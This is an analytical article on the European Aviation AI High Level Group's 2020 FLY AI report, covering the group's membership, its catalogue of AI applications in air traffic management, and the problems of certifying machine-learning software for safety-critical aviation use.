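# The FLY AI report of 2020 and the European Aviation High Level Group on AI

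## How the group was formed and who sat on it, 2018 to early 2020

*The FLY AI Report*, by the European Aviation AI High Level Group, is a 74-page study of artificial intelligence in European aviation. EUROCONTROL, the intergovernmental organisation that coordinates European air traffic, published it on 5 March 2020 with the subtitle *Demystifying and Accelerating AI in Aviation/ATM*. Air traffic management (ATM) comprises the services that keep aircraft apart, balance traffic against capacity and organise airspace. The group's members came from EU bodies, industry, the military and the air traffic controllers' federation. The report describes AI applications already in use or under development, names six ways to speed up adoption and ends with an action plan.

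### Institutions and terms

EUROCONTROL's membership extends well beyond the EU. The British aerospace trade association ADS counted 41 member states in 2019, including Turkey, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. National providers control most of the air traffic over these countries, but EUROCONTROL runs one control centre itself, at Maastricht, for the upper airspace over Belgium, the Netherlands, Luxembourg and north-west Germany. It has also been the EU's Network Manager since 2011, balancing traffic and capacity across the European network. On 6 May 2019 the European Commission reappointed it to that role for 2020 to 2029.

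Much of the argument about where aviation can safely use AI first depends on how serious a mistake can be in air traffic control compared with flow management. A controller watches a block of airspace called a sector and tells the pilots in it by radio to climb, turn or slow down so that no two aircraft come too close. Flow managers do most of their work before the aircraft arrive. They compare the number of flights due to enter each sector with the number its controllers can handle. If too many are due, they can open another sector, reroute some flights or hold them on the ground. A bad instruction from a controller can contribute to a collision, while a bad forecast in flow management usually causes delay or gives a controller an uncomfortably busy half hour.

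EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, drafts EU aviation safety rules, certifies aircraft and approves the organisations that build and operate them. The SESAR Joint Undertaking is a public-private partnership that runs SESAR, the EU's research and development programme for modernising air traffic management. The EU and EUROCONTROL founded the partnership, which had 19 members in 2020.

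In machine learning, engineers fit a program's behaviour to data instead of writing it out as rules. A program fitted to several years of flight plans and the routes the aircraft actually flew can estimate where tomorrow's flight will depart from its plan. EASA (2020), in its *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 1.0*, contrasted this with older "expert systems", which engineers still program in the traditional way. The aviation High Level Group used a broader definition of AI that covers both kinds, taken from the Commission's High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence. The Commission set up that separate group in June 2018 to advise on AI policy across the whole economy.

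### From a conference to a working group

Flight delays were the background to the group's formation. In 2018 the European network handled over 11 million flights, and delay per flight doubled from the year before, according to EU Reporter's *Aviation Strategy for Europe* (2019). Violeta Bulc, then the EU's transport commissioner, called the prospect of further delays unacceptable. Meanwhile, EASA was approaching AI from the safety side, and in October 2018 it set up an internal task force to work out how AI would affect its rules, procedures and staff.

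EUROCONTROL held its first conference on AI in aviation in Brussels on 23 May 2019, in partnership with Airbus. ADS's *Inaugural EUROCONTROL conference addresses AI and aviation* (2019) gives the attendance as more than 400 aviation leaders, while an attendee from NATS, the British air traffic control company, put it at over 300. The keynote speakers came from Airbus, the Commission's directorate for AI and digital industry, and OKRA Technologies, whose founder Loubna Bouarfa drew on experience of machine learning in healthcare. One panel discussed other sectors, with speakers from IBM Watson, Ryanair and the French research centre CNRS. The head of the SESAR Joint Undertaking chaired another on how AI could reshape aviation, with panellists from Airbus, Dassault Aviation, Thales and NATS.

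Eamonn Brennan, EUROCONTROL's director general, told the conference that the few independent initiatives under way across the industry were "not enough". He committed EUROCONTROL to agreeing a common approach with the industry and the EU bodies to gain the benefits of AI "while managing the negative aspects and societal impacts".

The High Level Group came out of that commitment. Aviation Week's *Eurocontrol Nurtures AI In Air Traffic Management* dated its creation to the conference, but the members did not meet until the autumn. The kick-off meeting took place at EUROCONTROL's Brussels headquarters on 16 September 2019, according to *European Aviation Artificial Intelligence High-Level Group*, a notice from IFATCA, the international federation of air traffic controllers. The members were to deliver a report by the end of the year, a target IFATCA called ambitious. They missed it by about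 two months, but they surveyed a whole sector and agreed on recommendations in under six months. The report cites a Commission paper of 19 February, so they were still editing it late that month.

### What the group set out to do

The mission had six parts. Members were to explain AI to a wider aviation audience, describe what it meant for companies and public bodies drawing up their own AI strategies, and identify what was holding back broader adoption. They were also to identify changes to the surrounding framework, especially for network management, that would "accelerate, and intensify" AI development and promote its use, and to agree on recommendations with an action plan.

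The premise of this mission was that European aviation should have more AI. The members examined the obstacles at length, but nobody had asked them to judge whether the sector needed AI or to compare it with other ways of spending the same money. Their report is best read as a case for adoption, written by people who knew the obstacles well. Bosman (2021), one of EUROCONTROL's five participants, summed up the focus as "what we can do TODAY" in the slide presentation *Fly AI*.

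The scope covered the business-to-business services, both civil and military, that control centres, airlines, airports and manufacturers provide to one another. The members interpreted air traffic management broadly to include the parts of avionics (the electronics on board aircraft) and U-space (the planned European traffic services for drones) that relate to it.

They also agreed on a vision in which European aviation and network operations "shall rely on 'Trustworthy Human Centric AI' solutions", wording that uses the vocabulary of the Commission's AI policy. The High Level Group used "trustworthy" to mean lawful, ethical and robust, and applied it to the people and processes around an AI system as much as to the system itself. Such AI was meant to improve operational performance and international competitiveness. It was also meant to support existing EU plans, including the Digital European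 Sky, a blueprint for digitising air traffic infrastructure, and the European ATM Master Plan, which sets modernisation priorities.

### Four pressures on European aviation

The High Level Group argued for urgency on the grounds of capacity, complexity, climate and digital change, but gave figures mainly for capacity and climate.

The network handled 11.1 million flights in 2019, 0.9% more than in 2018. En-route delay, which arises from limits in the airspace between airports, fell by 8%, from 19 million minutes to 17.5 million, or 1.57 minutes per flight when flights without delays are included. Delay had risen so sharply in 2018 that the 2019 average was still 88% higher than in 2017. Calculated from these figures, the average was about 0.84 minutes in 2017 and 1.7 in 2018, which agrees with EU Reporter's statement that delay doubled between those years.

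The forecast that accompanies these figures is less reliable. Citing a EUROCONTROL study of long-term growth, the High Level Group wrote that 1.6 million passengers could be left without a flight by 2040. EU Reporter had put the 2040 forecast at 1.5 million flights that the network could not accommodate and 160 million passengers unable to fly. Across 1.5 million flights, the group's number would mean roughly one passenger per aircraft, so it appears to be a mistake, too low by a factor of a hundred. This weakens the group's argument by understating the problem.

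The group's argument about complexity was qualitative. Drones, very-high-altitude vehicles, a possible new generation of supersonic airliners and remotely piloted military aircraft would all fly at different speeds and heights from ordinary traffic, and controllers would need more automation to handle the mix. Controllers already had tools that warn of a coming conflict between two aircraft or of a flight too close to the ground. The group called machine learning inside such tools "a reasonable future option" but said it still needed significant research.

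On climate, the group pointed to the Commission's Green Deal and its aim of a climate-neutral Europe by 2050. Across the states of the European Civil Aviation Conference, flights had grown by 4.54% between 2017 and 2019, while aviation's carbon dioxide emissions had grown by 9%. Excess emissions from inefficient air traffic management had stayed at roughly 6%. The group offered these figures as a reason to optimise routes with AI. They support that case, but they also show that the gains from better routing are limited, since even perfect air traffic management in 2019 would have saved less than the increase of the previous two years.

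The fourth pressure, digital transformation, differed from the others because it was largely existing EU policy. The Digital European Sky called for more automation, secure data-sharing, and air traffic control services that no longer depend on the equipment's location. The members argued that AI would help deliver these and would also open the market to newcomers from outside aviation.

### Who took part

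The group's report ends with the names of 26 participants. Sorted by the kind of body that each represented, they divide as follows.

| Type of body | Organisations | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| Network coordination | EUROCONTROL | 5 |
| EU civil bodies | European Commission's transport department (3), SESAR Joint Undertaking (2) | 5 |
| Manufacturers | ASD, the European aerospace and defence industry association (1), with Airbus (1), Thales (1) and Honeywell (1) on its behalf | 4 |
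| Military | European Defence Agency (2), NATO (2) | 4 |
| Airports | Heathrow (2) and Munich (1), on behalf of the airports' association ACI EUROPE | 3 |
| Airlines | IATA, the airlines' association | 2 |
| Air traffic control providers | CANSO, the providers' association | 1 |
| Staff | IFATCA, the controllers' federation | 1 |
| Digital industry | DIGITALEUROPE, a technology trade association | 1 |

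EUROCONTROL and the EU's civil bodies supplied ten of the group's 26 members. The organisations that employ most of Europe's air traffic controllers shared one representative. The controllers, whose working lives the recommendations would change most directly, also had one. IFATCA, their international federation, said its task was to ensure that the report covered the operational point of view.

Experts from the European Defence Agency, the EU's body for defence cooperation, contributed to the report, and NATO attended as an observer, according to the cover. According to the foreword, the document does not express the official views of either organisation. The recommendations on shared data and cybersecurity extend to military air traffic but do not commit any defence organisation.

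The report's list of participants does not match the partners EUROCONTROL announced. In the press statement, published on the SESAR Joint Undertaking's website and by ATC Network as *European partners deliver first 'FLY AI' report*, Brennan thanked experts from 14 organisations. One was IFATSEA, the federation of the technicians who maintain air traffic systems, but none of the 26 participants represented it. The statement also lists these technicians among the workers AI could help, while the same passage in the report's executive summary omits them. Brennan did not name DIGITALEUROPE, although its representative Ray Pinto, who had chaired a panel at the May conference, is among the participants. *A European perspective on artificial intelligence in aviation/ATM* (2020), a EUROCONTROL position paper dated the day the report was published, gives a different total of 13 partners.

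EASA's absence matters most because several of the recommendations concern certification, which is EASA's responsibility. The agency is not among the 26 participants or the partners Brennan thanked, and AIhub's *Fly AI report* (2020), an account of the report from that November, also omits it. EASA had joined by February 2021. In the presentation *EASA AI Roadmap 1.0*, Soudain (2021), the agency's AI project manager, claimed "active participation" in the High Level Group. Two years later, EUROCONTROL's *FLY AI Forum 2023 Day 1* (2023) listed EASA and IFATSEA among the "founding" actors, but not DIGITALEUROPE. EUROCONTROL gave no explanation with any of these lists. EASA may have advised informally in 2019 or joined only after publication, and the lists do not show which.

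The list of participants includes nobody from a university or an AI laboratory, although academic researchers had spoken at the May conference. The High Level Group conceded that aviation had built few connections with the academic world of AI. The list also includes no passenger associations. The business-to-business scope may make that less surprising, but Adina Vălean, Bulc's successor as transport commissioner, presented the report as a way to improve the passenger experience. Pilots' associations were also missing, even though the members named pilots among the people AI would assist.

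### Publication in March 2020

The report appeared just after two other European documents on AI. EASA published its AI Roadmap 1.0 on 7 February 2020 to explain how it would prepare to certify and regulate AI in aviation, and to give industry something to respond to. The Commission's White Paper on AI, published on 19 February, was meant to foster "excellence and trust" in AI across every sector of the economy.

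The High Level Group reviewed EU policy and found that general AI initiatives took no account of aviation, while aviation programmes were fragmented and mostly lacked a strong focus on AI. The members considered either building a self-contained AI framework for aviation or adapting the general initiatives to the sector. They chose to combine the two approaches, reusing general AI tools and services where they could.

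Six days after the report's publication, the World Health Organization declared COVID-19 a pandemic. Within weeks, most of the air traffic on which the group had based its capacity figures had stopped.

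## The survey of AI applications in March 2020

The catalogue takes up 19 of the report's 74 pages and was the group's main evidence that AI was, in the words of a chapter title, "already in the sky". Of its 24 numbered entries, 23 describe AI applications or research projects in European aviation, and the last describes a 48-hour hackathon at Athens airport in 2019. Topics include traffic flow, airport operations, avionics, military drones and cybersecurity.

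At least 19 entries describe work by organisations with a representative in the group. Six cover EUROCONTROL projects, including one shared with Thales. Thales, Honeywell and Heathrow have three more each, the European Defence Agency has two, and Airbus and SESAR have one each. Some of the text is barely altered publicity. Airbus's entry includes a press release dateline, "Toulouse, 16 January 2020", and one of Heathrow's describes a trial as running "from now until March" without giving the year.

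The group charted the maturity of selected applications only. Sorting all 24 entries by the status given in their texts produces this count:

| Status in March 2020 | Entries | Which ones |
|---|---|---|
| At least partly in daily use | 4 | Heathrow's help for connecting passengers; route prediction at Maastricht; Honeywell's fuel and maintenance software; the Network Manager's flight-plan processing |
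| In use or close to it, but the text is unclear | 3 | Satellite-navigation monitoring; EUROCONTROL's traffic forecasts; Thales's traffic predictions |
| On trial at an airport or in flight | 4 | Heathrow's runway cameras; Heathrow's aircraft spacing and stand cameras; Airbus's automatic take-off; the collision-avoidance system ACAS X |
| In research or development | 12 | Among them speech recognition, climb prediction and the Estonian remote tower |
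| Not an application | 1 | The hackathon |

The four applications in daily use helped people plan traffic, process paperwork, save fuel or get passengers to a connecting flight, and none of them kept aircraft apart.

### Traffic prediction at Maastricht

Flow managers at the Maastricht centre need to know hours ahead how many aircraft each sector will receive. Flight plans are unreliable for this because controllers often reroute flights already under way, for instance when a military area on the direct route is not in use. The centre's Traffic Prediction Improvements tool is trained on past flights to predict where such changes are likely. An initial version went live in January 2018 in the Brussels sector, where a large military area complicated planning. According to the European Aviation AI High Level Group, it halved the average sideways error in predicted routes from London Heathrow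 to Berlin Tegel and Copenhagen.

By March 2020 the developers had an advanced prototype of a second version, which predicted position, height and timing together. The centre's older software first calculates a trajectory from the flight plan using fixed rules. Neural networks, programs that fit many adjustable weights to examples, then use the whole trajectory and additional data to produce a corrected one. Planning software works out which sectors the corrected trajectory crosses and adds the flight to each sector's expected count. A flow manager can also test how a military reservation or a traffic restriction would change the prediction.

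The correction combines two techniques. Convolutional networks, which come from image processing, scan a grid for patterns among neighbouring cells. Recurrent networks, which the group associated with language translation, process a sequence in order and carry information from each step to the next, which suits a trajectory because each position depends on the one before. *Deep-Learning Based Reduction of Uncertainty in MUAC's Operational System* (Belkoura, 2021) explains that the Maastricht developers mapped military areas onto a two-dimensional grid and gave the network each waypoint's coordinates instead of its name, so that the tool would keep working if waypoint names or area boundaries changed.

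The prototype improved horizontal accuracy by more than 47% and vertical accuracy by more than 27% for flights that had not yet reached Maastricht's airspace. The older predictions for these flights were often poor. It is hard to tell how much these gains matter without knowing the size of the original error. A 47% improvement could reduce the average error from ten nautical miles to about five, or from two to about one, and the second change might make little difference to a sector count.

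Belkoura found that a better trajectory did not always produce a more accurate sequence of sectors. One reason is that controllers sometimes skip a sector by passing a flight directly to the one after it. The developers trained a separate recurrent network to predict these skips and put its first batch into service within two weeks. If the network wrongly predicts a skip, the aircraft is left out of that sector's count and the flow manager may underestimate the workload there. Belkoura therefore treated false skips as more serious than missed ones.

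The group wrote that development of the deployed applications had been "extremely fast" in all cases, often taking less than two years from concept to implementation, and attributed this to the applications not being safety-critical. The catalogue rarely gives both a start and a finish date, so the speed is hard to check. Maastricht's experience also complicates the explanation, because the software may well have been written quickly, but persuading the organisation to use it was slower. According to an account of the project in an article by Paul Bosman, the group's chair, in ECAC News' *Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (2021), acceptance took "a lot of time and effort", particularly in the safety department, even though the tool introduced no new kind of failure.

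The trajectory tool also expanded gradually. The developers added four traffic flows in December 2019 and surveillance data in October 2020, but by June 2021 the tool covered only 10–15% of Maastricht's traffic. Santurbano (2023), in *Bridging Research and Operations*, listed route deviations, take-off times and skipped sectors among its functions and called it the first operational use of AI in air traffic management worldwide. The High Level Group had earlier called it one of the first. The German control centre at Karlsruhe has used Maastricht's wider planning software since 2023, but Santurbano did not specify whether that includes the neural networks.

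### Flight plans and routes

The clearest benefit in the catalogue is in processing flight plans. Airlines send their plans to the Network Manager, where staff handle by hand any that the software cannot process. Conventional improvements raised the share processed automatically only from 96.32% in 2014 to 96.79% in 2016. After the Network Manager introduced data science techniques in 2017, the share reached 98% by the end of that year and 99.5% in summer 2019.

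At 30,000 plans a day, 96.79% leaves about 963 for staff to handle and 99.5% leaves 150, so a rise of less than three percentage points cut the manual work by 84%. However, the calculation compares a whole year with a summer, and a plan can pass automatically without the software having corrected it properly. The saving in labour looks real, but AI's share in it is less certain. The techniques served "to identify specific and complex patterns that could be automated", which may mean that analysts used machine learning to find recurring errors and then wrote ordinary rules to fix them.

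The same entry describes two less mature projects. One tested whether machine learning could suggest better routes to airlines, first on Madrid–London and Catania–Rome and then on 30 city pairs. Neither of the two shortlisted models performed best on every city pair, so the developers considered switching between them depending on how much the routes for each pair varied. The other project predicted take-off times. Its developers saw a risk of endless loops if a prediction changed a value that the system for allocating departure slots had already used, and they recommended keeping the prediction separate from that value.

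EUROCONTROL continued the work on routes. By late 2021 it had fully developed PREDICT AI, a tool that suggests routes based on an airline's past choices, according to ECAC News. In *Learning to Rank Flight Routes for Improved Air Traffic Demand Predictions*, Dalmau, Gascó and colleagues (2024) explained that route prediction still mattered because many airlines file their plans only a few hours before departure, so flow managers have to act before they have complete information.

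### Speech, landing times and climbs

Controllers give most instructions by radio and then enter much of the same information into their system by hand. MALORCA, a SESAR project that ran from 2016 to 2018, tested whether speech recognition could replace this manual entry and adapt cheaply to a new airport. The researchers recorded more than 100 hours of radar data and radio speech from the approach areas of Vienna and Prague. They built a basic recogniser and then trained it on recordings without human transcripts, adding these in four batches to simulate month-by-month learning. The share of commands it recognised rose from about 80% to 92% in Prague and from about 60% to 83% in Vienna.

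According to the catalogue, these rates were high enough to reduce controllers' workload, but it includes no measurement of workload. The software failed on about one command in twelve in Prague and one in six in Vienna. The controller types in a missed command as before, but if the software misrecognises a command, false data remain in the system until somebody notices. The recognition rate does not distinguish between these two errors. CANSO's webinar slides, *AI in ATM* (2021), include a warning from the control-room supplier Frequentis that recognition is "never 100%" and that errors can disrupt controllers and add to their work.

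DFS, the German air traffic control provider, gave more useful figures for its prediction of landing times at Munich. When the software predicted a landing in 15 minutes, 68% of aircraft landed within 1.4 minutes of the predicted time and 95% within 2.8 minutes. An airport can judge from these figures whether the predictions are accurate enough for its purpose. DFS called such accuracy "practically impossible" with conventional methods but gave no conventional result for comparison.

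DFS also tried to predict how fast aircraft climb, which varies widely. When two aircraft look likely to pass within six nautical miles of each other, DFS's existing software projects the latest rate of climb forward with a margin of 500 feet per minute either way. Over six minutes that margin grows to 3,000 feet, which can set off needless alarms. A neural network predicting six minutes ahead had a mean error of 600 to 700 feet for two selected aircraft types. This was below the vertical separation minimum of 1,000 feet, and DFS concluded that it could narrow the margins.

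The mean alone does not justify that conclusion. Suppose the network is wrong by 3 levels for 90 of every 100 flights and by 35 levels for the other ten. The mean error would be 6.2 levels, in line with DFS's result, but ten aircraft would be 3,500 feet from their predicted altitudes, and a safety margin has to cover them. DFS included a chart of the error distribution but gave no rate of missed conflicts. At the CANSO webinar, a safety specialist from HungaroControl, the Hungarian provider, said systems must perform reliably in rare situations and proposed setting acceptable ratios of false positives and false negatives in advance.

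### Satellite navigation and the choice of measure

EUROCONTROL's entry on satellite navigation shows the problem of measurement most clearly. An airport ground station can broadcast corrections to satellite signals so that aircraft can land in poor visibility. The ionosphere, an electrically charged layer of the upper atmosphere, delays the signals, and a sharp change in the delay from one place to another can make the corrections wrong. EUROCONTROL therefore monitors the ionosphere over Europe for such changes. Its software flags possible cases, and skilled staff check them by hand.

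Between October 2012 and the writing of the entry, the staff checked 16,084 candidates and found that 1,641 were real and the other 90% were measurement errors. EUROCONTROL used these labelled cases to train a neural network to sort candidates, and created extra examples by rescaling and reversing the originals. A program that labelled every candidate a false alarm would be about 90% accurate on these data but would miss every real case. The share of real cases the network detects and the share of its alarms that are real would be far more informative than accuracy.

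EUROCONTROL reported only that the network's classification was "3 times better" than the previous technique. That could mean that it made a third as many mistakes overall or that three times as many of its alarms were genuine. The entry does not give the number of real cases the network misses, which matters most for safety.

EUROCONTROL froze the network after training so that it would not keep learning in use. OPSGROUP, a website for pilots and flight operators, nevertheless described the system as "constantly updating its analysis".

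### The catalogue as evidence

Almost all the figures come from the organisations that built or sold the applications. Honeywell put the savings from its Forge software at "up to" $200,000 in fuel and $40,000 in maintenance per aircraft per year, which are best cases, and gave no average. Thales reported prediction errors 30–60% lower than those of the "classical algorithms" that surveillance data providers use. EUROCONTROL called its 2018 traffic forecast 104% more accurate than a baseline that repeated the previous year's growth. An error cannot shrink by more than 100%, so this presumably means the baseline's error was about twice as large.

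These measures cannot be compared with one another, and the catalogue gives no common failure rate. Thales's entry on PureFlyt, a flight management system, describes AI used in testing rather than in the product. Thales used AI to simulate two billion cases, which it considered equivalent to 100 million flight hours. OPSGROUP instead described PureFlyt as having the brain of a captain who had flown 100 million hours.

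The editing was also loose. Three paragraphs on Heathrow's cameras appear almost word for word in entries 6 and 16, and they take up most of entry 16, which is about spacing aircraft in strong winds. Entry 20 is titled "Runway exit prediction" but describes a data platform, while entry 12 explains the prediction. In the summary table, the references for speech recognition and Airbus's automatic take-off are swapped. The table also lists biometric boarding, which no entry describes.

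The High Level Group offered the catalogue as "a good indication of the large spectrum of applications", and it succeeds as one, showing that many organisations were working on many different problems and that a few had tools in service. In its position paper, EUROCONTROL (2020) made the stronger claim that the report was a "comprehensive study" of current use. *Machine Learning roadmaps for aviation*, from datascience.aero, is more accurate. It describes the report as "far from being complete, exhaustive or detailed", but still the largest attempt at an overall view of AI in aviation.

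The group discussed problems more openly in its lessons from early projects than in the catalogue. Developers had struggled to obtain even partial datasets, because aviation data were scattered among organisations without common rules for sharing them. Predictions based on historical data were doubtful because the future might differ from the past. Hidden biases could make a tool unsafe, and an improvement in one place could harm performance elsewhere. Even the most advanced algorithms could produce "impossible results", so people who understood the operation still had to check the output intensively.

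The group also wanted "rapid and brutal" decisions about which projects to continue, and wanted developers to be encouraged to keep trying even if only a minority of attempts succeeded. If most attempts fail, a catalogue of promising projects is a selective sample. None of the 24 entries describes a project abandoned because the AI did not work. The closest is an arrival-time calculator at Leipzig, which DFS shut down because the airport stopped using the arrival procedure it supported.

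### Plans and later developments

Several of the most ambitious entries described plans. Heathrow's control tower is 87 metres high, and low cloud can surround it while the runways below are clear. Controllers must then use radar to check that an aircraft has left the runway, and they allow extra time between landings. NATS was installing 20 cameras with image-recognition software from the Canadian company Searidge to alert controllers when the runway was free. It planned to observe more than 50,000 arrivals and believed the system would recover all the lost capacity. The entry gives no rate for the dangerous error of reporting a runway clear while an aircraft is still on it.

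Airbus had just performed an automatic take-off using onboard cameras and image recognition instead of the usual ground-based radio guidance, and planned automatic taxiing and landing by mid-2020. Estonia's air traffic control provider was collecting images at Tartu to train software to distinguish aircraft, people, vehicles and wildlife for a controller working remotely. It expected the system to be operational in 2021 and intended to install it at all four regional airports. Thales promised PureFlyt for 2024.

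NATS and Searidge also developed a digital tower prototype with more than 100 cameras at Singapore's Changi airport, which ECAC News described in late 2021. NATS's *The future is now* lists airspace modernisation and a tool for balancing demand with capacity among the company's uses of AI. EUROCONTROL developed the software in entry 16, COAST, which uses machine learning to calibrate the spacing of arriving aircraft.

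Bosman (2021) reported in *Information Management and Artificial Intelligence* that by September 2021 EUROCONTROL alone had more than 30 new AI applications and was working with EASA on predicting climbs and descents. EUROCONTROL's reporting had not improved as quickly. For example, it gave an accuracy of 84% for a new tool that estimated a day ahead when busy airports would need traffic restrictions, but did not state how often such restrictions occur. Corry (2026) reported in *Key takeaways from FLY AI 2026 event at Innovation Hub of Eurocontrol* that the exhibits at the November 2026 FLY AI event still included speech recognition, now for catching errors when pilots read back instructions.

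## Trust, safety and certification: the report's case and the rules that followed, 2020 to 2026

Developers would have to show that machine learning was safe before it could be used to keep aircraft apart, and the usual ways of showing this did not suit software that learns from examples. The European Aviation AI High Level Group devoted a chapter of its report to the problem. Its members thought that air traffic control providers could already approve some machine-learning tools under existing rules, but that safety-critical uses needed new methods.

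### Why learned software is hard to assure

Conventional aircraft software starts from written requirements, for example that a warning must sound if the landing gear is still up below a certain height. Programmers write code to meet each requirement, and testers check that it does. An inspector can trace any line of code to the requirement behind it, and any requirement to its code and tests.

Machine learning breaks this chain because, as Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, much of a learned system's behaviour comes from its training data, and nobody can match an individual weight in a neural network to a requirement. Testers also normally check that their tests have run every part of the code, since a part that never ran may hide an error. This check stops working for a neural network because almost any input runs every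 part, so one test can achieve 100% coverage and reveal almost nothing about other inputs.

A trained network that no longer changes responds consistently to similar inputs, but it is difficult to predict how it will respond to a situation that the training data did not cover. Moving the network from the powerful computers used in training to the smaller ones on an aircraft can also alter its behaviour slightly.

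### Certifying aircraft, approving ground systems

An aircraft manufacturer must convince EASA that each system performs its intended function correctly and safely, with evidence traceable through every stage of development. The High Level Group accepted that this process would have to change for machine learning.

Ground systems came under a different rule, Regulation (EU) 2017/373, which requires an air traffic control provider that changes its system to show that the change is safe in its specification, design, implementation and validation. The provider sets safety criteria to suit the scope of the change. The group wanted providers to use SESAR's method for AI, which examines how much risk a system removes when it works and how much it adds when it fails.

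The group wrote that the ground framework "should remain fully appropriate", which is a fair description of the legal test because the regulation sets a goal and leaves the method open. But a provider needs evidence to pass that test, and much of it was still missing. The same chapter calls for new procedures to check training, detect tampering and estimate the remaining risk in an AI system's suggestions.

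The group's practical example was the Maastricht centre's prediction tool. The group concluded that the existing framework could cover tools that are safety-relevant but not safety-critical, provided that developers validate them continuously and plan for their failures. The tool is a precedent, but a narrow one, because it only helps flow managers plan. Its approval did not show how a provider would approve a network that predicted for a controller that two aircraft would miss each other. The group also called the "trajectory prediction tool" operational without distinguishing between its versions, although the version that predicted height and timing was still a prototype.

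The contrast between air and ground has since lessened. EASA's *Notices of Proposed Amendment (NPAs)* include an August 2022 proposal for assessing the conformity of air traffic management equipment, and by December 2025 the agency was making routine updates to the specifications. This change was not specific to AI.

### Human variation and ACAS X

The group argued that two air traffic controllers may solve the same conflict in different ways, so in terms of determinism there was "really no difference with the situation today", and AI "can thus also be certified".

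A frozen network is probably more repeatable than a controller, but that doesn't address regulators' main worry, which is how it will behave in unfamiliar conditions. Regulators tolerate variation among controllers because they know a lot about how trained people behave. A controller will often recognise a strange situation, slow the traffic down and ask a colleague, while a network may give a wrong answer with no sign of doubt. Controllers' mistakes are also partly independent of one another, but copies of a program share the same flaws and can fail at several centres on the same day.

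The group's example of certifiable AI was ACAS X, the successor to TCAS, which tells pilots to climb or descend when a collision is close. Its designers calculate the best advice in advance for a very large number of possible encounters and store the results in a table. In flight, the software estimates the aircraft's current situation and looks up the advice.

ACAS X is a good precedent for certifying decisions that no programmer wrote by hand, but a weaker one for neural networks. Engineers can inspect its fixed table entry by entry and run it through simulated encounters. A neural network has no such entries, and it calculates an answer for any input, including inputs unlike its training examples. The group mentioned research in which a neural network replaced the table, took up far less space and still outperformed TCAS. To certify that version, a manufacturer would have to show that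 the network reproduces the table closely enough everywhere, above all near the points where the right advice switches from "climb" to "descend".

ACAS X was also not yet an established precedent in Europe in 2020. The catalogue described the concept of ACAS Xa, the version meant for airliners, as still being defined, and EASA did not consult on introducing it into European airspace until May 2023.

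### Licensing software like a pilot

The group listed seven features that a future approval process might include: learning assurance, formal methods (mathematical proofs about a program's behaviour), testing, explanation, licensing, in-service experience, and assurance for systems that keep learning in use. The list came from discussions in a joint committee of two standards bodies, EUROCAE in Europe and SAE International in the United States. A developer would need only some of the features, depending on the product and its risks.

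The most unusual idea was to license software. Pilots and controllers qualify by demonstrating their skill over hundreds of hours, and the group quoted a NASA study suggesting that software might do the same over "hundreds of thousands of simulated hours, and thousands of real hours". A record of good performance would then replace an "implied guarantee of perfection".

If a system runs for T hours without a dangerous failure, the 95% upper bound on its rate of such failures is about 3/T per hour. This assumes that failures occur at a constant rate of λ per hour, so the probability of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). Setting that probability to 5% and solving for λ gives the bound, −ln(0.05)/T.

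| Hours without a dangerous failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate per hour |
|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 100 million | 1 in 33 million |
| 3 billion | 1 in 1 billion |

Certification guidance for large airliners sets a target of one in a billion per flight hour for catastrophic failures, and one in 100,000 for "major" failures, which significantly reduce safety margins. These targets apply to aircraft functions. For the software inside those functions, regulators prescribe how rigorously it must be developed rather than a failure rate. The one-in-a-billion target does not automatically apply to ground tools either, since the provider sets criteria for each change.

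Test hours could therefore help a lot in showing that an advisory tool was safe, but they could not be enough for a system whose failure might destroy an aircraft. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take 1,000 years to fly three billion hours. The 100 million hours of simulated tests that Thales claimed for PureFlyt would fall short of that total by a factor of 30, even if they produced no dangerous failures.

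Simulated hours also count only if the simulator reproduces the rare conditions that cause failures. A substantial software update restarts the count, which is awkward because the group wanted to make certification compatible with frequent updates. The group suggested quickly re-testing each new version against the full range of normal and abnormal conditions.

Pilots qualify without demonstrating a failure rate of one in a billion. Examiners can infer a pilot's general competence from a small sample of flying because the pilot is a person, but they have no similar grounds for extrapolating from a network's test results. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has since warned against treating AI as a person. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the agency wants designers and developers to be accountable, and decisions to be traceable to requirements.

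Other evidence can fill part of the gap. A separate monitor can check whether the inputs resemble the training data and, if they do not, switch to a conventional system. If the network fails dangerously once in 100,000 hours and the monitor misses one such failure in 10,000, the combined rate is one dangerous failure in a billion hours. But that figure holds only if the monitor's misses are independent of the network's failures, and bad weather, for instance, might cause both. EASA and Daedalean's *CoDANN II*, a study of neural networks that detect other aircraft visually, covers such monitoring along with conventional tracking and estimates of uncertainty. Formal methods can also prove that a network never breaks a particular rule over a defined range of inputs, though somebody still has to choose the right rule and range.

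### Just culture and liability

Under aviation's principle of "just culture", employers do not punish staff for mistakes consistent with their training and experience, but do not tolerate gross negligence or deliberate violations. The aim is to encourage people to report errors. The High Level Group wanted to extend the principle to software suppliers, on whom safety would increasingly depend. Programmers, like controllers, need to be able to report mistakes without fear. It is less clear what the principle means for a supplier as a company, which may have commercial reasons not to disclose a defect.

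On liability, Regulation 2017/373 already required providers to arrange insurance. The group added that contracts with outside developers should specify who pays for damage, and that liability rules should take account of AI's potential to improve safety. It also suggested that a good performance record might help define the liability regime. Such a record is relevant to whether a system should be in service, but it does not determine who should compensate victims when the system fails. The group formally recommended only to consider whether the rules for AI suppliers needed to change, particularly where software makes decisions that controllers or pilots normally make.

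### Controllers and AI as one team

The group proposed the Joint Human Machine System, in which designers treat the operator and the AI as a single team. Operational staff would take part in the design from the start. They would need to understand how the AI works, what it is doing at a given moment and how it might go wrong, and to keep enough skill to take over.

How much explanation is useful depends on the time available. A flow manager planning several hours ahead can examine why a tool expects a sector to be busy, but a controller with a minute to separate two aircraft has no time to read a chart of contributing factors. The group called for more research on explanation but did not distinguish between these cases.

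If AI allowed a controller to handle 20 aircraft instead of the previous maximum of 12, a failure would leave even a perfectly skilled controller with eight too many. The fall-back procedure therefore has to reduce the traffic safely as well as hand over control. The group recognised that falling back could cause considerable delay or environmental impact. It also expected controllers in highly automated centres to lose skills, and recommended new training for rare emergencies.

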